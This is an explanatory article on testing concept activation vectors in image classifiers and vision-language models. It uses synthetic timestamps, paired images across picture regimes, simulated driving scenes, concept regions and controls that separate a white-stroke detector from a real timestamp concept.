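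There is some evidence that networks give related concepts overlapping directions when they have more concepts to represent than neurons. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which words appeared in a passage of text. With 10,000 words and 1,000 neurons, the months of the year formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay near "December". The overlap was useful because the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

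Stronger compression made related words cluster more, and so did weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. With more neurons, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular. These results make overlap plausible in image classifiers but don't establish it, because image classifiers are much larger and have a different task.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that the overlap between directions also depends on how one measures lengths and angles. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the first neuron's output by 10 changes them to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Forcing two concept directions to be perpendicular in the original units is therefore partly arbitrary, even if the concepts are unrelated.

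The perpendicular CAVs did well in practical tests. Erogullari and colleagues used a diffusion model to add a necktie to portraits by moving along each type of CAV. The ordinary CAV also added a moustache and glasses, whereas the perpendicular one added mainly the tie.

They also planted a shortcut in CelebA by adding a timestamp to 40% of the blonde images and 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to half of the timestamped images and 10% of the rest. Removing the ordinary timestamp CAV from VGG16 made it slightly more accurate on timestamped images but much less accurate on clean ones. With the perpendicular CAV, the network did well on both.

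This is good evidence that the penalty reduces collateral damage, but weaker evidence that the CAV matches the network's timestamp direction. The correction subtracts a multiple of the CAV that depends on the image's score along it. A CAV that ignores boxes and hair colour will give most clean images similar scores, so the correction will hardly change them, even if the CAV doesn't match the timestamp direction.

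The researchers could answer the question with sample-wise directions, because they added both the stamps and the boxes themselves. They could stamp clean images, average the differences in activations, and measure the angle between that average and the CAV before and after the penalty. Doing the same for the boxes would show whether the network's directions for stamps and boxes are perpendicular in the first place.

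## Does a high score show that the model represents the human concept?

An alignment score evaluates an explanation method, not the network it explains. For the green box in ResNet18, Bareeva and colleagues' pattern-CAV scored far higher than their filter-CAV. Both were computed from the same images and layer, so the difference must come from the method. The higher score shows that the pattern-CAV is a good estimate of how adding the box changes the activations.

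People often want to conclude more than this, for example that the network represents timestamps, or that the method would also work for concepts that matter to doctors. The argument needs four premises:

1. The two images in each pair differ only in the concept.
2. The network responds to the concept in one consistent direction.
3. This response is to the concept as people define it.
4. What holds for the synthetic concept also holds for natural ones.

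Using a program to print a stamp on a photograph changes little else in the image, although other edits can have side effects. A high score is direct evidence that the sample-wise directions are consistent, because no vector can score well when they disagree. But this evidence covers only the kinds of photograph and stamp in the test. The score doesn't show what the network's response means, or anything about other concepts.

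### One concept in different kinds of picture

If every timestamp in a test has the same font and colour, the directions may agree only because the stamps look alike. A harder test uses pictures that share a concept and little else, such as a handwritten 3 and a hand with three fingers raised. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) ran such tests on 46 vision networks and ten concepts. They call each kind of picture a regime. For the change from two to three, the regimes were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

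The researchers used approximate pairs because a photograph of two fingers can't be turned into one of three fingers without changing something else. Within each regime, they matched every image of "two" with an image of "three" to minimize the total distance between the paired activation vectors, which came from each network's final layer. They then subtracted one vector in each pair from the other.

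To measure consistency within a regime, they computed the cosine between each difference and the average of the other differences, then averaged the cosines. The result is almost the alignment score of a pattern-CAV. To compare two regimes, they scored the average difference from one against the pairs from the other.

The matching affects these scores but not the average directions. Suppose two images of "two" have the activations (0, 0) and (0, 4), and two images of "three" have (3, 0) and (3, 4). Matching the closest images gives a difference of (3, 0) for both pairs. Matching them the other way gives (3, 4) and (3, −4). The average difference is (3, 0) either way, but the cosines with that average are 1 for the closest pairs and 0.6 for the others. Choosing the closest pairs therefore makes a regime look more consistent than arbitrary pairs would.

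These results are for the change from two to three in three of the networks. The supervised network learned from class labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions.

| Network | Score within a regime | Score across regimes | Comparisons across regimes no better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.03 to 0.05 where above baseline | 8 of 12 |
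| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0 of 12 |
| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 0 of 12 |

Within each regime (digits, fingers, dots or spheres), the supervised network responds to the change in a consistent direction, but the directions for different regimes are almost unrelated. Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity. Over all networks and concepts, scores were above the baseline in 99.1% of tests within a regime and 52.2% of tests across regimes.

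Directions carried over in 99.3% of tests for dog to horse and 94.6% for young to old, but in only 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest the rates differ because dogs keep their shape in a sketch and old faces and old hands both have wrinkles, whereas pictures of three things may have no visible feature in common.

Beating the baseline is a weak requirement. The baseline uses random pairs of images, whose differences point in many directions and so have an average cosine near zero with any vector. But two unrelated concept directions rarely have a cosine of exactly zero, and about half the time it is positive. With enough images, two such concepts could pass the test. Comparing the direction for "two to three" with the direction for "clean to dirty" would give a stricter baseline.

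The sizes of the scores are more informative. Dividing a score across regimes by the score within the second regime gives roughly the cosine between the two regimes' directions. For dots and spheres, the cosine is about 0.4 in CLIP and 0.7 in SigLIP, or angles of about 66 and 45 degrees. The two directions are far from identical even in SigLIP, although both regimes show groups of separate round objects.

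Some networks seem to have a partly shared direction. For all ten concepts, networks with more consistent directions within regimes also had more consistent directions across regimes. In these networks, a direction from one regime could classify images from another once the researchers had set the cut-off with five images per class from the new regime. This transfer would be unlikely if the overlap were an accident.

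A timestamp test could detect this kind of fragmentation or miss it, depending on which stamps it uses. Suppose a network responds to four styles of timestamp in four perpendicular directions. A CAV tested on one style could score 1, but no single vector could score above 0.5 on an equal mixture of all four, even though the response to each style is perfectly consistent.

### Simulated road scenes

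A driving simulator can produce much cleaner pairs than a search through existing photographs. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered road scenes that were identical except for one concept. The concepts were whether an object was present, how many objects there were, where they were, and which way they faced. Each concept had two sets of scenes. For presence, one set added a pedestrian and the other a traffic barrel. They tested five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, including one model in two versions.

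Linear classifiers were trained on 400 images per class for most distances and tested in a simulated town excluded from training. Up to 20 metres, they detected pedestrians and barrels almost perfectly from the middle layers of the vision part onwards. They mostly failed to detect which way a pedestrian was walking.

The researchers then compared the classifiers' weight vectors. Vectors for the same concept applied to different objects, such as the presence of a pedestrian and the presence of a barrel, were generally more similar to each other than to vectors for other concepts. For the direction that pedestrians and bicycles faced, the cosine similarity was at most 0.20.

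This similarity may have little to do with vision. The weights came from the model's last layer, at the position where it produces its answer, and the questions about pedestrians and barrels could both be answered "yes" or "no". A direction that separates "yes" from "no" would be similar for both questions even if the model represented pedestrians and barrels in unrelated ways.

Another experiment partly avoids this problem. Theodoridis and colleagues asked the models for a brief description of an image and added or subtracted a classifier's weights in an earlier layer. In one example, this removed a person from the description of a country road. The barn and the cornfields remained, though a stop sign became a yield sign. Such changes are evidence that these weight vectors affect how a model describes the scene. But they are filter-CAVs, so the study doesn't show how closely they match the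 change caused by adding a pedestrian. The researchers could measure this by subtracting the activations of their paired scenes.

The study also gives an example of information that no direction in averaged activations can capture. One set of scenes showed a truck with either its left or right blinker on. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole image, the classifiers did little better than guessing throughout the vision part of every model. When they averaged the left and right sides separately, accuracy at 5 metres reached about 85% in one model and 73% in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0%.

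For example, suppose a light detector outputs (5, 0) at the left and right positions when the left blinker is on, and (0, 5) when the right one is on. Both averages are 2.5, so the sample-wise direction for averaged activations is zero. If both positions are kept, the direction is (−5, 5). A researcher who averages first could wrongly conclude that the layer contains no information about the blinkers.

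### A region instead of a direction

When a concept has no single direction, an analyst can represent it by a region of the activation space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain why this may be necessary even in an accurate classifier. They consider a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer needs flat boundaries only between these classes, and its training doesn't require one between striped and plain animals.

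Suppose a network places tigers at (0, 0), lions at (4, 0), cows at (0, 4) and zebras at (4, 4). A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can recognise every class. But the striped animals occupy opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the others. The striped and unstriped animals both have a mean of (2, 2), so the pattern-CAV for stripes is (0, 0). Adding stripes moves a lion by (−4, 0) and a cow by (4, 0), so the effects cancel even though each is large.

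Crabbé and van der Schaar's method uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two activation vectors are, to compare how densely images with and without the concept surround each point. A support vector machine with this kernel then draws a curved boundary around the places where the concept is common. In the example, the region for stripes could be two separate patches, one around the tigers and one around the zebras.

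Tests of this on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds generally used 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. The curved boundaries classified unseen examples more accurately than flat ones, especially in layers near the output.

They also replaced the TCAV score with a TCAR score, the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept's region. They compared both scores with the share of images in which people had labelled the concept as present:

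| Data | Correlation with TCAR | Correlation with TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR because the TCAR score estimates the share it is compared with, whereas TCAV is meant to measure the concept's influence on the class score. If a network recognised zebras entirely by their shape, an accurate TCAR score for stripes would still be close to 1, while an accurate TCAV score would show no influence. The results are good evidence that regions describe where a concept occurs, but not that they explain predictions better.

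A region also doesn't provide one vector that an engineer could add to the activations or train out of the network. A researcher could still test it with paired images, by checking whether adding stripes moves an image into the region. *Explaining Explainability* suggests that researchers assess clusters in activation space as an alternative to CAVs. The fragmented directions that Sonthalia and colleagues found are a reason to do so, though several CAVs, one for each regime, might work as well.

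Neither regions nor sets of CAVs show what the network is responding to. For example, a region with a flexible boundary can enclose images with grass as easily as images with horses.

### A network that reacts to white strokes

A layer might have one neuron that responds to any sharp white stroke and no other neuron that responds to timestamps. Suppose adding a white timestamp changes the activations by (3, 0) in every photograph. The pairs are clean, the directions agree perfectly, and the pattern-CAV scores 1. But the network has nothing we would call a concept of a timestamp, because it would react the same way to a scratch, a white hair or the word "left" printed in a corner.

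Training could easily produce such a network. Pahde and colleagues stamped only melanoma images. If few other photographs contain sharp white strokes, a stroke detector predicts melanoma from the stamps just as well as a detector for dates and times, so training doesn't favor the more specific concept.

Looking at examples may not reveal whether a direction represents timestamps or just sharp white strokes. The image regions that Pahde and colleagues retrieved for their pattern-CAV mostly showed the timestamp, but a stroke detector would pick out the same regions in a dataset where most sharp white strokes belong to timestamps.

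To tell the two apart, a researcher has to add marks that share some properties of a timestamp but not others:

| Mark added to the photograph | White strokes? | Text? | Timestamp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original white timestamp | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same timestamp, cut up and rearranged into meaningless lines | Yes | No | No |
| A white word in the same font | Yes | Yes | No |
| White digits in an impossible order, such as 39:71 | Yes | Yes | No |
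| A black timestamp in another font | No | Yes | Yes |

A stroke detector would respond to the first four marks but not to the black timestamp. A text detector would respond to every mark except the meaningless lines. A network with something close to the human concept would respond differently to timestamps than to the other three marks, whatever their colour or font.

The comparison should include more than the cosine between two directions. Suppose that in a second network, the first neuron responds to white strokes and the other responds to dates and times. A white timestamp adds (3, 2) to their activations and a white word adds (3, 0). The network distinguishes the two with its second neuron, but their cosine similarity is 0.83, so a researcher who looked only at the cosine might think that this network also treats words as timestamps.

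The difference is clearer in a pair where the timestamp replaces the word. The direction is (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2) in the second network and (0, 0) in the stroke detector, because the responses to the white strokes cancel and only the response to the timestamp itself remains.

A researcher choosing these controls has to decide what counts as a timestamp. Most people would include yellow digits and exclude the word "left", but they might disagree about a date handwritten on a ruler. Each control rules out only the explanation it was designed for. A network that passes all of them might still respond to any two numbers separated by a colon, such as a football score.

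How much this matters depends on the task. An engineer who wants to stop a skin-cancer classifier from relying on stamps may be satisfied with removing its response to all white strokes, as long as strokes don't matter for diagnosis. But someone who claims that the network understands dates needs much stronger evidence.

### Existing controls

Pahde and colleagues did not report tests with rearranged digits, other text or new styles of timestamp. Sonthalia and colleagues made comparisons between regimes that are close to the test with new styles and show why that test is useful. The supervised network had a consistent direction from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 3, but the digits' different shapes would be enough to produce it. Only the comparisons with the other regimes show that this direction has little to do with the number of fingers or dots.

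In the simulated road scenes, classifiers trained on InternVL3.5, one of the small vision-language models, detected both pedestrians and barrels well. But the weight vectors for pedestrians and barrels were much less similar to each other than in the other models. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that this model encodes which object is present rather than that something is there. A researcher who had tested only pedestrians would have missed this difference and could have called the vector "presence".

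*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) used controls to test the link between a concept and a class. It paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated to them, textures with great white sharks and colours with aprons. TCAV's significance test found an influence in every case, a false positive rate of 100%.

They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels many times, computes a new CAV each time, and checks whether the real CAV has a larger effect than the shuffled ones. Together with a modified sensitivity score, the test gave false positive rates of 5% for colours and 13% for textures. Both rates were zero after a correction for the number of tests.

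These percentages rely on Pfau and colleagues' intuition that the networks ignore texture in sharks and colour in aprons. Elsewhere in the study, they changed the contrast or texture of an image and measured the effect on the network's output. The same check on sharks and aprons would have shown whether the controls were valid.

Their controls also wouldn't expose the stroke detector. If white strokes raise the melanoma score, the timestamp CAV has a real effect on that class, and a valid significance test should find it. The researcher's mistake is calling it a timestamp CAV when it represents white strokes.

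### From timestamps to lesion borders

Timestamps and brightness are unusually convenient concepts because a short program can add either to any photograph without changing the lesion. Dermatologists are more interested in properties of the lesion itself, such as whether its border is irregular.

Every lesion already has a border, so an edit that makes the border irregular has to replace one outline with another. Pushing parts of the outline outwards enlarges the lesion, and pulling other parts inwards to compensate may remove pigment that also affects the diagnosis. The new outline usually makes the lesion less symmetrical too. There are countless ways to make a smooth border irregular, and each might give a different sample-wise direction.

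Some of these changes are almost part of the concept. It is hard to imagine a border becoming very irregular while the lesion stays perfectly symmetrical. We can say what a perfect pair would look like for a timestamp, but to do the same for an irregular border, people would first have to agree on which changes belong to it.

Real artifacts such as band-aids lie between the two. Their shape, size and colour vary naturally, but they are still separate objects on the skin. Bareeva and colleagues' results suggest that even this variation lowers the score. Averaged over the three networks, the pattern-CAV from paired images scored 0.82 for the green box and 0.73 for reflections, but only 0.48 for both band-aids and skin markings. The lower scores probably mean that the sample-wise directions agree less.

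The benefit of using a pattern-CAV to correct a network also varies. In an earlier version of their paper, Pahde and colleagues corrected three networks for real rulers, skin markings and band-aids. In VGG16, accuracy on images with a pasted ruler rose from 72% to 79% with the pattern-CAV and to between 74% and 77% with the filter-CAVs. For skin markings, accuracy stayed at 75% with every method.

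In ResNet18, the pattern-CAV brought the TCAV score closer to 0.5, reducing the distance from 0.45 to 0.35 for rulers and from 0.39 to 0.30 for markings. The filter-CAVs hardly changed it. In EfficientNet-B0, no method improved accuracy for any of the three artifacts, and the pattern-CAV lowered it from 82% to 79% for band-aids. The advantage of pattern-CAVs therefore extends to some real artifacts, but it is smaller and less reliable than for planted timestamps.

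In the driving study, Theodoridis and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on simulated scenes at 5 metres to real street photographs. The classifiers detected whether a pedestrian was present with 82 to 98% accuracy, depending on the model. They counted pedestrians correctly in 62 to 90% of cases, where guessing among the five possible answers would give about 20%.

The high accuracy on real photographs is encouraging because simulated scenes have simpler textures and less varied objects. But the count test used only 52 photographs, and the researchers did not test position or orientation on real images. High accuracy also shows only that the classifiers still separate the images, which their weights could do without matching the change in activations that a real pedestrian causes.

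### What failure on a known answer implies

There is a good argument for synthetic tests even if none of these gaps can be closed: failing an easy test is stronger evidence against a method than failing a hard one. If a method can't find the direction of a clearly visible timestamp, even when a researcher can make thousands of clean pairs, there is little reason to trust it on irregular borders.

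The timestamp test can be much better at ruling methods out than at confirming them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all candidate methods work on natural concepts, and that 95% of those that work pass the test, along with 40% of those that don't. Passing then raises a method's chance of working from 50% to 70%, while failing lowers it to 8%.

This depends on the synthetic concept being easier for the same method, which isn't guaranteed. A method might fail on timestamps because the training data contained very few of them, but still do well on a property that every lesion has. Rankings can also change between artifacts. Bareeva and colleagues found this in EfficientNet-B0, where the pattern-CAV from ordinary images was far ahead for the green box but behind for reflections.

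Filter-CAVs tilt away from the concept direction because they use some neurons to cancel unrelated variation in others. Skin tone, hair and lighting produce such variation whether the concept is a timestamp or an irregular border. Knowing this cause gives an engineer good reason to expect a similar tilt for the border, even without a clean pair of images to measure it.
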